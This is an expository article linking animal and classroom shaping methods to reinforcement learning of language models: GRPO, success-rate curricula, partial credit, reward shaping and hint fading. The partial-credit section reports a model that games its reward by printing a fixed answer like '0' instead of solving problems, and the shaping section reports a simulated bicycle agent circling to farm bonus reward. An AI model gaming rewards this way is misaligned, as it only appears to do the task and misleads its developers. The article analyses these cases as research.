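Under a fixed rule, food is plentiful at the end of each stage and scarce at the start of the next, so the trainer can't tell whether a change in behavior came from the new criterion or from the drop in food. Platt (1973), in *Percentile Reinforcement*, described procedures that separate these two effects. Galbicka (1994), in *Shaping in the 21st Century*, recommended them to teachers and therapists to make shaping consistent across trainers.

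A trainer using a percentile schedule ranks the learner's last $m$ responses from worst to best and reinforces the next response if it beats the one at rank $k$, where

$$k = (m+1)(1-w)$$

and $w$ is the share of responses that the trainer wants to reinforce. The last $m$ responses divide the scale into $m+1$ intervals, counting the two open ends. If the learner's performance is steady and has no pattern from one response to the next, the new response is equally likely to fall into any of these intervals. Since $m+1-k$ of them lie above rank $k$, the chance of beating that rank is $(m+1-k)/(m+1)$. Setting this equal to $w$ gives the formula.

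Suppose a pupil is learning to keep working at a task, with $m = 19$ and $w = 0.5$. Then $k = 20 \times 0.5 = 10$, and the tenth of 19 ranked responses is the median. If the median of the last 19 work periods is 40 seconds, a period of 41 seconds earns a token. Each new period replaces the oldest one in the list. Once the median reaches 55 seconds, a period of 41 seconds earns nothing, but the pupil still earns a token about half the time.

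Setting $w$ to 0.25 gives $k = 15$, a stricter criterion. Setting it to 0.05 gives $k = 19$, so the pupil must beat all of the last 19 periods. *K-Schedules Meet Precision Measurement* (2020) warns that teachers who reinforce only personal bests will reinforce very rarely, and recommends percentile schedules for learners who need more frequent reinforcement. Percentile schedules only require the trainer to rank responses, not measure them. For someone learning to drink through a straw, a trainer could rank holding the glass lowest, directing the straw into the mouth higher, and sucking on it highest.

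*Response acquisition* (Galbicka, Kautz and Jagers, 1993) tested whether the criterion changes behavior when the share of reinforced responses stays the same. Thirty rats pressed a left lever any number of times and then pressed a right lever to end the trial. At first, a third of trials ended with food regardless of the number of left presses, and the rats averaged about three left presses per trial. The researchers then set a target of 12. A run of left presses earned food if it was closer to the target than two thirds of the recent runs on the same side of the target, so food still followed about a third of trials.

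The average rose to just over 10 presses in about 20 sessions, and 29 of the 30 rats eventually made runs near the target. Longer runs took more time, so most of the rats were earning less food per minute than before and would have eaten more by keeping their runs short. One rat went back to short runs after reaching about 12. Another made almost only single presses for about 15 sessions before it began to change. Rats whose runs had varied more at the start tended to reach half the target sooner, but initial variation didn't reliably predict how soon they came closer to 12.

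Increasing the number of past responses, $m$, improves the estimate of what the learner can do until the list includes old responses that no longer represent the learner. Athens, Vollmer and St Peter Pipkin (2007), in *Shaping academic task engagement with percentile schedules*, used the method to increase how long four students stayed engaged in schoolwork. It worked best with a fairly long list of 20 observations, but four students are too few to make 20 a general rule.

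*Dissecting the Percentile Schedule Equation* (Milyko, 2011) compared $w$ values of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90 in college students doing a simple computer task. With positive reinforcement, 0.50 and 0.90 gave similar results and the largest improvements. *The Efficacy of Reinforcement Schedules and Knowledge of Results* (Bakken, 2001) found no significant effect on the reaction times of 16 students, some of whom saw a message of praise when they beat their own median or reached their own top 10%. The groups were tiny, and the praise may not have been a reinforcer.

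### GRPO and the learner's own performance

Like a percentile schedule, GRPO compares each response with the learner's own performance. A percentile schedule ranks the response among past ones, while GRPO compares it with the mean score of a group of attempts made at the same time, so the comparison stays current and a developer can enlarge the group without including old behavior. GRPO also makes below-average attempts less likely, whereas a pupil who misses the median under a percentile schedule just gets no token.

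The resemblance is weaker than it looks when the checker only marks answers right or wrong, as in the running example. In any group with both correct and incorrect attempts, a correct attempt scores above the mean, so the other attempts affect the size of the update but not which responses it strengthens. The standard therefore stays at "correct" throughout training.

With graded scores, the standard does move. Suppose a reward model scores essays from 0 to 10 and the average early in training is 4. Training makes an essay that scores 5 more probable. After the average has risen to 7, training makes the same essay less probable. The standard rises with the model's performance, so nobody has to decide when to raise it.

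| | Percentile schedule | GRPO, right-or-wrong score | GRPO, graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a response must do | Beat rank $k$ of the last $m$ | Be correct, in a mixed group | Beat the group's mean |
| Share of responses strengthened | About $w$ | The success rate | Depends on the spread of scores |
| What happens to the others | They earn nothing | They become less probable | They become less probable |

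Some developers also use percentiles directly. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) describes an NVIDIA method that encourages shorter responses. In each group of responses, the one with the shortest reasoning and the one with the shortest final answer can each earn a bonus, but only if its quality is at or above the group's 80th percentile. As the model improves, a response has to be better to qualify.

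### Choosing problems by success rate

A developer who keeps the right-or-wrong checker can still control how often the model succeeds by choosing which problems to give it. Giving the model problems that it solves half the time has much the same effect as setting $w$ to 0.5. This changes the task but not the criterion, as with the rats whose light kept getting shorter. A developer can also make a hard problem easier by giving the model the start of the solution.

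The argument for a success rate of 50% is that GRPO learns from differences between attempts, and these are most likely at that rate. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, two attempts have different outcomes with probability $2p(1-p)$, since either one can be the success. The product $p(1-p)$, which is also the variance of a right-or-wrong reward, is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, 0.09 when $p$ is 0.1 or 0.9, and zero when the model always fails or always succeeds.

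A simplified model shows what this does to the speed of learning. Let a single number $z$ determine the success rate through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The slope of this curve is $p(1-p)$, so the plain policy gradient moves $z$ by an amount proportional to $p(1-p)$. GRPO divides the advantages by their standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which leaves a step proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Multiplying the step by the slope gives the change in the success rate:

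$$\Delta p \propto \sqrt{p(1-p)} \times p(1-p) = [p(1-p)]^{3/2}$$

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same expression for GRPO. By this formula, an update on a problem with a 50% success rate raises that rate about 12 times as much as an update on a problem with a 5% success rate.

The chance of getting a mixed group falls more gradually. *ThinkPrior* (2026) puts it at 0.992 for groups of eight when the success rate is 50%, and at 0.337 when the rate is 5% or 95%. With groups of 16, the second figure rises to 0.56, so larger groups let a developer use a wider range of problems.

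*Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) proposes $p(1-p)$ as the measure for choosing questions, but notes that the existing proof of its merits assumes a very simplified learning setting. The simplified model above is also limited, since it covers only one update on one problem. It predicts how fast a language model improves at a problem it sometimes solves, but not whether practice on such problems will help it with much harder ones.

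Developers have several ways to find suitable problems. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) filters problems throughout training, keeping those with success rates in a middle band. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) trains a second model to predict how much the rewards in a group will vary, because a predicted success rate can be misleading. If the predictor can't distinguish a problem that the model always solves from one that it never solves, it may predict 50% for both, even though the model would learn nothing from either.

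Experiments support training on problems of medium difficulty, but not a target success rate of exactly 50%. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-weight model on 3,036 easy, medium or hard programming questions. Easy questions brought faster gains at first, but medium ones led to equal or better performance overall. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), adding harder problems almost always helped as long as the base model could solve them occasionally. Training on problems it never solved in the sampled attempts gave results that varied by model and test.

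Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, asked whether a model should stay with medium problems or move on to harder ones. They sorted school mathematics problems into five bands by the model's current success rate, which they updated during training. A model that stayed in the middle band reached 64.5% on the test. Models that moved up to the harder fourth band reached 65.9%, but accuracy fell to 64.1% when they went on to the fifth. These are averages of three runs on one set of problems, and the fourth band added only 1.4 points, so the experiment is better evidence against moving to problems that are too hard than for any particular schedule.

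A problem's difficulty also depends on the model solving it. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b on 15,470 problems that GPT-5-nano did not solve every time. Nearly a third of the problems moved between the groups "never solved", "sometimes solved" and "always solved". Raising gpt-oss-120b's response limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of hard problems from 33.1% to 10.6%. A difficulty ranking made for one model or length limit can therefore be a poor guide for another.

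Difficulty curricula partly resemble the staged tasks that animals learn. Both raise difficulty in stages, and in both cases moderate difficulty works better than starting with nearly impossible tasks. But the reason for avoiding easy tasks is different. A pigeon that succeeds every time still gets food, which maintains and may strengthen its behavior, whereas a model that succeeds every time gets no update. This may be why laboratories can wait for rats to score above 75%, and why Milyko's students did as well with 90% of responses reinforced as with 50%. Developers shouldn't copy these figures, because under the GRPO formula learning is fastest at a success rate well below 90%.

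### What programmers mean by shaping

In machine learning, "shaping" usually means something else. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines reward shaping as adding an extra term $F$ to the original reward $R$:

$$R' = R + F$$

Programmers do this when the original reward comes only at the end of a long task and they want the agent to get feedback along the way. Papers still refer to the older meaning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, cites Skinner's 1938 book *The Behavior of Organisms*.

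In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They added a reward for moving toward the goal but no penalty for moving away from it. The program learned to ride in circles near its starting point, because on each lap it collected reward while heading toward the goal and lost nothing while heading back.

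Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this problem. The programmer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might be higher the closer the bicycle is to the goal. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With an extra reward of this form, the best policies are exactly the ones that were best without it.

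To see why, add up the extra reward over an episode that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in between cancels because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the programmer sets the potential of the final state to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which the agent's actions can't change. The extra reward shifts the expected total of every policy by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking. With no discounting, a bicycle that completes a circle gets no net extra reward. Ng and coworkers also proved a converse, that for any extra reward without this form, there is some task in which it changes which policy is best.

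The theorem implies that potential-based shaping has no effect in GRPO unless the training program gives separate credit to separate steps. All 16 attempts start from the same input, so if each gets a single total score, shaping adds the same constant to every score in the group, and subtracting the group's mean removes it.

Reward shaping resembles behavioral shaping only superficially. In reward shaping, the programmer adds a term to the reward and leaves it there, so the agent gets the same bonus for approaching the goal throughout training. Because the bonus is permanent, the programmer needs a potential function to keep it from changing the goal. In behavioral shaping, the trainer moves the criterion, so an approximation that earned food yesterday may earn nothing today. A trainer teaching someone to ride a bicycle, for example, would stop rewarding the rider for merely approaching the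 goal after the rider had mastered it. Some programmers do reduce the extra reward as the agent improves, which brings their method closer to Skinner's.

### Partial credit for language models

Like others who use reward shaping, developers usually give language models partial credit to get some signal when full success is rare. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) supports this practice. It found that training raises a reward faster when the reward varies more among a model's responses. In some conditions, training with an imperfect reward that varied more even worked better than training with the true one.

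*SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives computer programs partial credit in steps. A program earns 0.2 for valid syntax, a total of 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and a total of 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests it passes. The steps resemble the ranked actions for drinking through a straw, but the lower steps continue to earn reward throughout training.

*Agnostics* (2025) trained a small model to write Lua programs, with a reward of 1 for passing all the tests or 0.2 for a program that ran to the end but printed a wrong answer. During training, the partial reward rose faster than the full one. The model often announced a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". It ended up solving fewer problems than a comparison model.

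Suppose an honest attempt passes 5% of the time, prints a wrong answer 45% of the time and crashes the other 50%. Its average reward is $0.05 + 0.45 \times 0.2 = 0.14$, while a program that always prints "0" gets 0.2. GRPO also inflates small differences in reward. If eight of the 16 programs crash and eight print a wrong answer, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.1, so the advantages are −1 and +1. The advantages would be the same if the eight wrong answers had been correct.

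Once the model could reliably write programs that run, a trainer would stop rewarding programs that do nothing more. GRPO does this to some extent by itself. When all 16 programs print "0", none has a positive advantage. If one attempt passes all the tests, the other 15 become slightly less probable. But a model that no longer writes real attempts at a solution will rarely produce that one success.

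Partial credit can fail even without such a blatant trick. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a reward for passing every test with one equal to the share of tests passed. Training used 16 attempts per problem and 768 updates. In the main experiment, partial credit sped up early learning, but the final scores with one attempt were almost the same: 40.9% of test problems solved with partial credit and 40.6% with the all-or-nothing reward. With 16 attempts, the model trained on partial credit solved fewer problems, 55.6% against 57.6%. Another model, Qwen3-4B, did worse with partial credit on both measures.

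The partial scores varied considerably, so a lack of signal doesn't explain the result. Li, Liu and colleagues argue that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being right, since a program with one small mistake may fail most tests while a crude shortcut passes most of them. When no attempt in a group is fully correct, the updates from partial successes also tend to point in different directions and cancel out. *Beyond Binary* (2026) also finds that plain partial-success rewards are biased, and proposes weighting tests differently to correct this. Li, Liu and colleagues tried weighting tests by difficulty and saw no improvement.

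They also tried something close to behavioral shaping. The model earned partial credit for the first 256 updates, and after that it earned reward only for programs that passed every test. It solved 40.6% of the problems with one attempt and 57.8% with 16, practically the same as the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward from the start.

A shaper would not have expected much from this experiment, because the model could already solve most of the training problems on some attempts, and the criterion changed only once, at a time fixed in advance. The problems it couldn't solve are a better test, because partial credit should have helped most on those. The model trained on partial credit throughout and the one trained without it both failed on 774 of the 3,521 training problems. Only one of the two models solved another 97, and each solved about half of those, so partial credit gave no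 overall advantage.

The moving criterion is therefore at best a partial counterpart to shaping, and only where scores are graded. GRPO raises the standard as the model improves, much as a percentile schedule does, but it also makes attempts that fall short less likely. Nobody has shown that raising the criterion in steps teaches a language model anything that a fixed criterion can't. A fairer test would start with problems that the model never solves and raise the required score whenever about half of its attempts meet it. The score would have to measure real progress toward a solution, which is much harder to do for a computer program than for a pigeon learning to raise its head.

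## Giving hints and taking them away

When a learner never meets the criterion, the trainer can help the learner meet it without changing the criterion. For example, a teacher who wants a child to name the color of a blue card can hold up the card and say "blue" for the child to repeat. The child then gives a correct answer on the first day, which the teacher can reinforce. In model training, the equivalent is a hint in the input. Like partial credit, a hint addresses the problem of a group of 16 attempts that all fail.

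Prompts have a well-known side effect. Some learners go on responding correctly only with the prompt, which behavior analysts call prompt dependence.

### How learners come to wait for help

Suppose the teacher shows the blue card, waits three seconds and then says "blue" if the child hasn't answered. The child gets a sticker for saying "blue" either way. Answering alone takes effort and may turn out wrong, while waiting takes three seconds and guarantees a right answer. Giving the same sticker for both therefore reinforces waiting. The teacher's voice, instead of the card, comes to control the child's answer.

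Teachers withdraw, or fade, prompts in three common ways. In most-to-least prompting, they start with the strongest help and weaken it. To teach hand washing, a teacher might first move the child's hands, later only touch a wrist, and finally point at the tap. The child makes few mistakes, but the teacher may keep giving help the child no longer needs.

Least-to-most prompting uses the opposite order. The child first tries alone. If that doesn't work, the teacher points, then touches, then guides, stopping as soon as the child succeeds. Every trial therefore includes a chance to act without help, but the child makes more mistakes and can get help by doing nothing.

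The third way is to keep the prompt the same and delay it. The teacher says "blue" immediately at first, then after two seconds, then after four. A child who knows the answer can get the sticker sooner by answering before the prompt. If getting the sticker a few seconds sooner makes little difference to the child, the delay won't help much.

All three remedies give the same reinforcer for prompted and unprompted answers. In 2013, Cividini-Motta and Ahearn studied a more direct remedy, keeping the better reinforcer for unprompted answers. A child might get a favorite toy for answering alone and only praise for waiting and repeating the teacher's word. But no remedy works best for everyone. When Gorgan and Kodak compared treatments for prompt dependence in 2019, the best one differed among their four participants.

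### Hints in a model's training

To use hints in the running example, a developer needs a reference solution to each problem. The training program adds the opening of the solution, say the first 60%, to the input after the problem. The model makes 16 attempts to finish the solution, the checker gives each a 1 or a 0 for its final answer, and GRPO computes the advantages as usual. The program leaves the hint's tokens out of the loss, so unlike demonstration training, it never trains the model to imitate them. Later the program shortens the opening, and at test time the model gets only the problem.

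The program removes the end of the opening first, so the model learns the last part of the solution before the earlier parts. Behavior analysts call this order backward chaining. For example, a teacher helping a child learn to put on a sock first pulls it past the heel and lets the child finish. On later days, the teacher stops at the heel, and then at the toes.

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) explains why this could work where ordinary reward training fails. A model that gets each step of a 16-step solution right half the time completes the whole solution once in 65,536 attempts. With the first 15 steps in the input, it succeeds half the time. Once the model has mastered the last step, the program can hide the fifteenth as well, and so on back to the first. The model then learns the solution in 16 stages, each starting with a success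 rate of about a half.

One test of the idea used an artificial task with a chain of 16 links. The model reads 16 bits and writes two bits for each. It can choose the first freely, but the second must be 1 if there is an odd number of ones among the input bit, the free bit and the previous link's second bit, and 0 otherwise. Demonstrations on 1,024 examples taught Llama-3.2-1B the format but not the rule, and during ordinary reward training its reward then stayed at 0.1, the amount given for correct format alone. With openings that shrank as the model improved, it learned the task in under 700 training iterations. An older method called R3, which mixes openings of all lengths from the start, reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

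Removing help in steps therefore taught the model something that demonstrations and ordinary reward training could not, but only on a task designed so that both would fail.

Unlike the child with the blue card, a model can't wait for a hint. The program decides whether the input contains one, and the model writes a full attempt either way. Some programs add a hint after the model has failed, but this doesn't reinforce failing. A group of failures produces no update by itself, and if the program replaces one of them with a successful hinted attempt, the rest become slightly less probable.

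A model could still become dependent on hints in another way, by getting good at finishing solutions that it can't start. The scoring doesn't discourage this, because hinted and unhinted successes earn the same reward of 1.

### Holding success near 50%

As a model learns, an opening that once let it succeed half the time may let it succeed nine times out of ten, and then most of the learning signal is gone. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) describes AdaPrefix-GRPO, which keeps adjusting the length of the openings so that about half the attempts succeed. At that rate, a group of attempts is most likely to include both successes and failures.

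1. Before training, the program tries openings of 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the reference solution on 512 problems, with four attempts each. From the results it estimates the length that gives 50% success on average, and starts all problems from that length.
2. It makes four more attempts at every problem at the starting length. Harder problems then get up to 15 percentage points more of the solution than the common length, and easier ones up to 15 points less. These offsets stay fixed.
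3. Each training step uses 64 problems with eight attempts at each. After every ten steps, the program takes the success rate over those 5,120 attempts, smooths it with earlier readings, and moves the common length toward the one that should give 50%.
4. Over roughly the last fifth of training, a falling limit on the length forces every opening down to nothing.

The adjustment in the third step draws a straight line through the last two readings. If openings of length $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ gave success rates $s_1$ and $s_2$, the next length is

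$$\ell_3 = \ell_2 + (0.5 - s_2)\,\frac{\ell_2 - \ell_1}{s_2 - s_1}$$

Suppose the model succeeded 62% of the time with 60% of the solution and 58% of the time with 55% of it. The formula gives 45%, but the program moves at most five points at a time, so it goes to 50%. When the two success rates are almost equal, the formula would divide by nearly zero, so the program instead halves the range that must contain the right length. It did this in 4 of 24 updates. The formula also assumes that only the length has changed between readings. If the model has improved in the meantime, the line through the two readings can slope the wrong way, but the five-point limit keeps the mistake small.

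Beliaev trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 6,800 hard mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others without hints. Every method had the same training compute budget, not counting the first two steps above.

| Training | Held-out problems solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 22.8% |
| Plain GRPO | 30.1% |
| Demonstrations, then GRPO | 33.1% |
| Openings of fixed lengths | 36.2% |
| Openings shrinking on a preset schedule | 36.8% |
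| AdaPrefix-GRPO | 48.2% |

Finishing a solution takes fewer tokens than writing a whole one, so AdaPrefix-GRPO went through the problems about twice on a budget that allowed plain GRPO one pass. The extra pass doesn't explain the result, because plain GRPO remained far behind when it got as many training steps, which took up to twice the computing. The model trained with AdaPrefix-GRPO solved 56.3% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, against 35.1% with plain GRPO. It also solved about 17% of the problems it had failed in all 16 attempts before training. The gain over plain GRPO was largest for the smallest model, 22 points with 0.6 billion weights, and fell to 9 points with 4 billion.

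Further runs tested the feedback and the final removal of hints separately. Fixed hint lengths with removal at the end reached 38.7%, and feedback without removal reached 44.8%, so feedback accounts for most of the improvement. Adding removal to feedback raised the score by 3.4 points, but there was only one run without removal, and each score is uncertain by about three points either way. Targets between 37.5% and 62.5% all gave scores of at least 46.5%, so aiming at exactly 50% hardly matters.

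Beliaev also points out that 50% success on the last part of a solution may teach less than 50% success on a whole problem, because the reward trains only the part that the model writes. Similarly, if a teacher always pulls the sock past the heel, the child practices only the rest of the task.

### What triggers help and what removes it

AdaBack, the method from Amani and colleagues' 16-link experiment, adjusts the help for each problem separately. The first time a problem comes up, the program reveals a random share of its solution, say 60%. If the average reward reaches a threshold, the program draws the next share from between 0 and 60%. If that share is 30% and the model falls short, the program next draws from between 30 and 60%. The help can increase again after a failure, but under this rule it never exceeds what the model had at its last success on that problem. The program gives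 no help on a few randomly chosen attempts.

On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, a Llama model with 1 billion weights scored 7.9% after reward training alone, 36.7% after demonstrations and reward training, and 39.2% with AdaBack and no demonstrations. Demonstrations followed by AdaBack gave 43.2%. But with a 3-billion-weight model, adding demonstrations before AdaBack lowered the score from 73.3% to 70.7%. AdaBack did not help models that soon solved nearly all their training questions anyway. It also has little information to use when the problem set is very large, because each problem comes up too rarely for the program to track the model's progress on it.

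AdaPrefix-GRPO and AdaBack resemble most-to-least prompting, since they start with enough help for the model to succeed often and then reduce it. *Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses least-to-most prompting instead. It gives no hints for about the first 15% of training, because the model soon solves many of the problems it fails at first. After that, if all attempts at a problem fail, it adds hints to the input, starting with those that reveal the least. The first hints give the relevant concept or formula, the next give a plan, and the last give calculation steps. Each of these three kinds of hint is given in four parts. Once an attempt succeeds, that attempt replaces one of the failed ones in the group.

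Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.9% on seven mathematics tests when trained with Scaf-GRPO, compared with 45.2% with plain GRPO. Going straight to the calculation steps gave 48.4%, and revealing each hint all at once instead of in installments gave 47.7%. These results fit the usual advice to prompt as little as possible, but they are less solid than the averages suggest, because the largest gain, on AIME 2024, came from solving 13 of 30 problems instead of 9.

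Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, ran Scaf-GRPO on their own problems with three models and found it slightly worse than plain GRPO on all three. Their own method, SAGE, also gives a hint when all attempts fail, but the current model writes it from the reference solution. The first hint is a short plan, and later ones are more informative if attempts still fail. SAGE beat plain GRPO by an average of 2.0, 1.2 and 1.3 points on the three models. In a separate test on very hard problems, hints that the model rewrote throughout training worked better than hints it had written beforehand, even when it rotated through ten of those per problem.

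SAGE gives hints only for problems the model has failed to solve without them, so any training that raises its unaided success will reduce the number of problems with hints. That number does fall during training, but the fall alone doesn't show that the model no longer needs hints.

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) never fade the help in *POPE*. They collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times in a row. For each one, they looked for the shortest opening of a human-written solution that led to at least one success. They then trained the model on equal numbers of problems with and without these openings. After training on 256 such problems, it solved 15.5% of them in one unaided attempt and 42.5% in 16 attempts, compared with 13.6% and 32.9% after ordinary reward training. When trained to imitate the full human solutions, it solved 2.0% and 12.4%.

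The benefit was greater when the training set also contained 1,000 easier problems. Ordinary reward training then improved performance on the easy problems but hurt it on the hard ones, and the model solved only 2.2% of the hard problems in one attempt. With the openings, it solved 14.0%.

*Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, PrefixRL, but its openings come from the model's own rare successes, which the team found by sampling until a correct solution appeared. Each problem comes in three versions that include 40 to 80% of a solution and one that includes none.

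| Method | What triggers help | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| AdaPrefix-GRPO (Beliaev) | Success below 50% across recent problems | Rising success, then a preset removal at the end |
| AdaBack (Amani and colleagues) | Reward below a threshold on the same problem | Reward at or above the threshold |
| Scaf-GRPO (Zhang and colleagues) | All attempts fail, after the first 15% of training | An unaided success |
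| SAGE (Liao and colleagues) | All attempts fail | An unaided success |
| POPE (Qu and colleagues) | 128 failures before training | Nothing, but half the inputs never contain it |
| PrefixRL (Setlur and colleagues) | Hundreds of failures before training | Nothing, but a quarter of the inputs never contain it |

### Measuring how much a solution relies on its hint

A hint can lead to a correct solution by giving the model an idea it might have had anyway, or by doing the difficult part for it. Xia and colleagues proposed a way to measure the difference. Let $x$ be the problem, $h$ the hint and $y$ a correct solution that the model wrote with the hint. The hint reliance of $y$ is

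$$\rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, h) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The program computes the second term by removing the hint and recalculating the probability of the same solution. If $\rho(y)$ is 0, the hint doesn't change that probability. A value of 0.7 means the hint about doubles it, and a value of 5 means the hint multiplies it by about 150.

Xia and colleagues average this over the correct hinted solutions to get a single number $\rho$ for the hint, which limits how low the unaided success rate can be. Let $p_h$ be the model's success rate with the hint and $p$ its success rate without it. The probability of writing a particular correct solution is the probability of succeeding at all times the share of that solution among the successes. Writing $P_h$ and $P$ for these shares with and without the hint,

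$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x, h) = p_h\,P_h(y), \qquad \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = p\,P(y)$$

Taking logarithms, subtracting and averaging over the correct hinted solutions gives

$$\rho = \log\frac{p_h}{p} + D, \qquad D = \sum_y P_h(y)\log\frac{P_h(y)}{P(y)}$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of shares. It is zero if the model's correct solutions are distributed in the same way with and without the hint, and positive otherwise. Since $D$ can't be negative, $\rho$ is at least $\log(p_h/p)$, and rearranging gives

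$$p \ge p_h\,e^{-\rho}$$

If the model succeeds half the time with a hint and $\rho$ is 0.7, its unaided success rate is at least $0.5 \times e^{-0.7}$, or about 25%. If $\rho$ is 5, this lower bound falls to about 0.34%. A group of 16 unaided attempts almost always includes at least one success at a 25% rate, but only about one time in 20 at 0.34%.

In the bound, $p$ and $p_h$ both describe the same model before any weight update. The derivation contains no training step, so the bound can't predict what training on the hinted solutions will add, although Xia and colleagues present it as a result about transfer from hinted to unhinted success.

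It also helps little with the problems that most need hints. If the model solves a problem 0.1% of the time alone and 50% of the time with a hint, $\rho$ must be at least $\log 500$, or about 6.2, however the hint is worded. If a hint gives 50% success with a $\rho$ of 0.7, the model could already solve the problem at least about a quarter of the time without it.

The measure is more useful for choosing between hints to the same problem. If two hints give the same success rate, $\log(p_h/p)$ is the same for both, and any difference in $\rho$ comes from $D$. With the lower-$\rho$ hint, the model's correct solutions are more like those it would write unaided. Rewarding such solutions may well help more once the hint is gone, but only an experiment can show this.

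In practice, Xia and colleagues divide $\rho(y)$ by the number of tokens in the solution so that long solutions don't get high values just for being long. The bound no longer holds for the divided value. In the problem with a success rate of 0.1% alone and 50% with the hint, if $\rho$ is 6.2 and the solutions are 1,000 tokens long, the value per token is 0.0062. Putting that into the bound gives a minimum unaided success rate of 49.7%, when the true rate is 0.1%. The value per token can still be used to rank hints, but the same total reliance on a hint gives a value ten times smaller in a solution ten times as long.

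They used this estimate, $\hat\rho$, to train a second model to write hints, in a system they call HiLL. When all eight attempts at a problem fail, the second model reads the problem, one of the failed attempts and the reference solution, and writes four hints. Each valid hint earns

$$R = s(\hat p_h; G)\; e^{-\max(\hat\rho,\,0)/T}$$

Here $\hat p_h$ is the measured success rate with the hint, $s$ is the chance of a mixed group, and $T$ is a setting, normally 0.3, that controls how much reliance counts. A hint that gives away the answer or a key calculation earns −0.2. The first model then trains on its attempts with the best hint.

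| Average on six mathematics tests | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| SAGE | 23.9 | 42.3 |
| HiLL, reliance ignored | 23.7 | 42.7 |
| HiLL | 24.6 | 44.2 |

Counting reliance in the hint writer's reward added 0.9 and 1.5 points. $\hat\rho$ rose steadily during training when the reward ignored reliance, but when the reward included it, $\hat\rho$ stayed low and the hints became shorter and contained less mathematics. On the Llama model, all three values of $T$ tested did better than ignoring reliance. The improvements are small, however, and every method's reported score comes from the saved version that did best on the tests. HiLL also took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long per training step as plain GRPO.

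Two published pairs of hints show what the reward favors. For a problem about intersecting lines, the hint writer trained to keep reliance low used 18 words to suggest introducing a parameter and then eliminating it. The other version used 108 words to set up the equations. In the second pair, the problem asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, which is 25, and the low-reliance hint includes the phrase "a result just above 25". A hint can evidently come close to giving away the answer without scoring badly on reliance.

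Wording affects the measure too. Xia and colleagues noticed that introducing a hint with "Here is a hint to help you:" increased reliance, because the model then wrote phrases such as "Given the hint", which it would be unlikely to write without one. They now append the hint without an introduction. This probably removes some real dependence, since a solution that refers to a hint makes no sense without it. But the finding also means that part of $\rho$ comes from mentions of the hint and not from the help it gives.

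### Do models trained with hints fail without them?

To show prompt dependence in a model, a researcher would need to train it with hints and find that its success with hints rises while its success without them lags well behind. Setlur and colleagues came close to the most demanding version of this test by training only on problems with openings. Success on the same problems without openings still rose. The model improved first with openings about as long as those used in training, then with shorter ones, and finally with none. When all the training openings were very long, success without openings took longer to improve, but the improvement was measurable after 800 steps.

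The models also did more than memorize the openings. On one problem, more than half of the openings referred to the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first the model used it in about 90% of its solutions when given an opening. Reward training made this approach rarer and strengthened another, based on a theorem of Dirichlet, which had appeared in fewer than 2% of solutions. The same shift appeared when the model solved the problem without an opening. Because all of a model's responses depend on the same weights, what it learns about finishing a solution also changes how it begins one.

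Setlur and colleagues also proved that adding hinted problems to the original ones doesn't change which policy is best, as long as the hints are openings of correct solutions that some policy available to the training could produce. A policy that solves every original problem can also finish the hinted ones, so the two goals don't conflict. But the proof describes the end of perfect training, and a real run, which stops much earlier, could still leave the model better at finishing solutions than at starting them.

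Qu and colleagues' experiment comes closest to producing dependence on hints. They usually instruct the model to study a partial solution and complete it, and the model often goes back over the earlier steps. In a second training run, they told it to continue without repeating or mentioning anything in the partial solution. Compared with the first run, the model did better when given partial solutions but worse on the same problems without them. Its unaided solutions also contained fewer of the ideas from the partial solutions.

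Qu and colleagues' explanation is that a model that works back through the opening reaches points it might also reach on its own, so what it learns from there is useful later. If it must continue from the end of the opening without going back over it, it practices in a situation it can't reach without help. For a teacher, this would be a reason to have the child do the whole task again after a prompted success. Continuing from the end only reduced transfer, though, and the model could still solve some problems without help.

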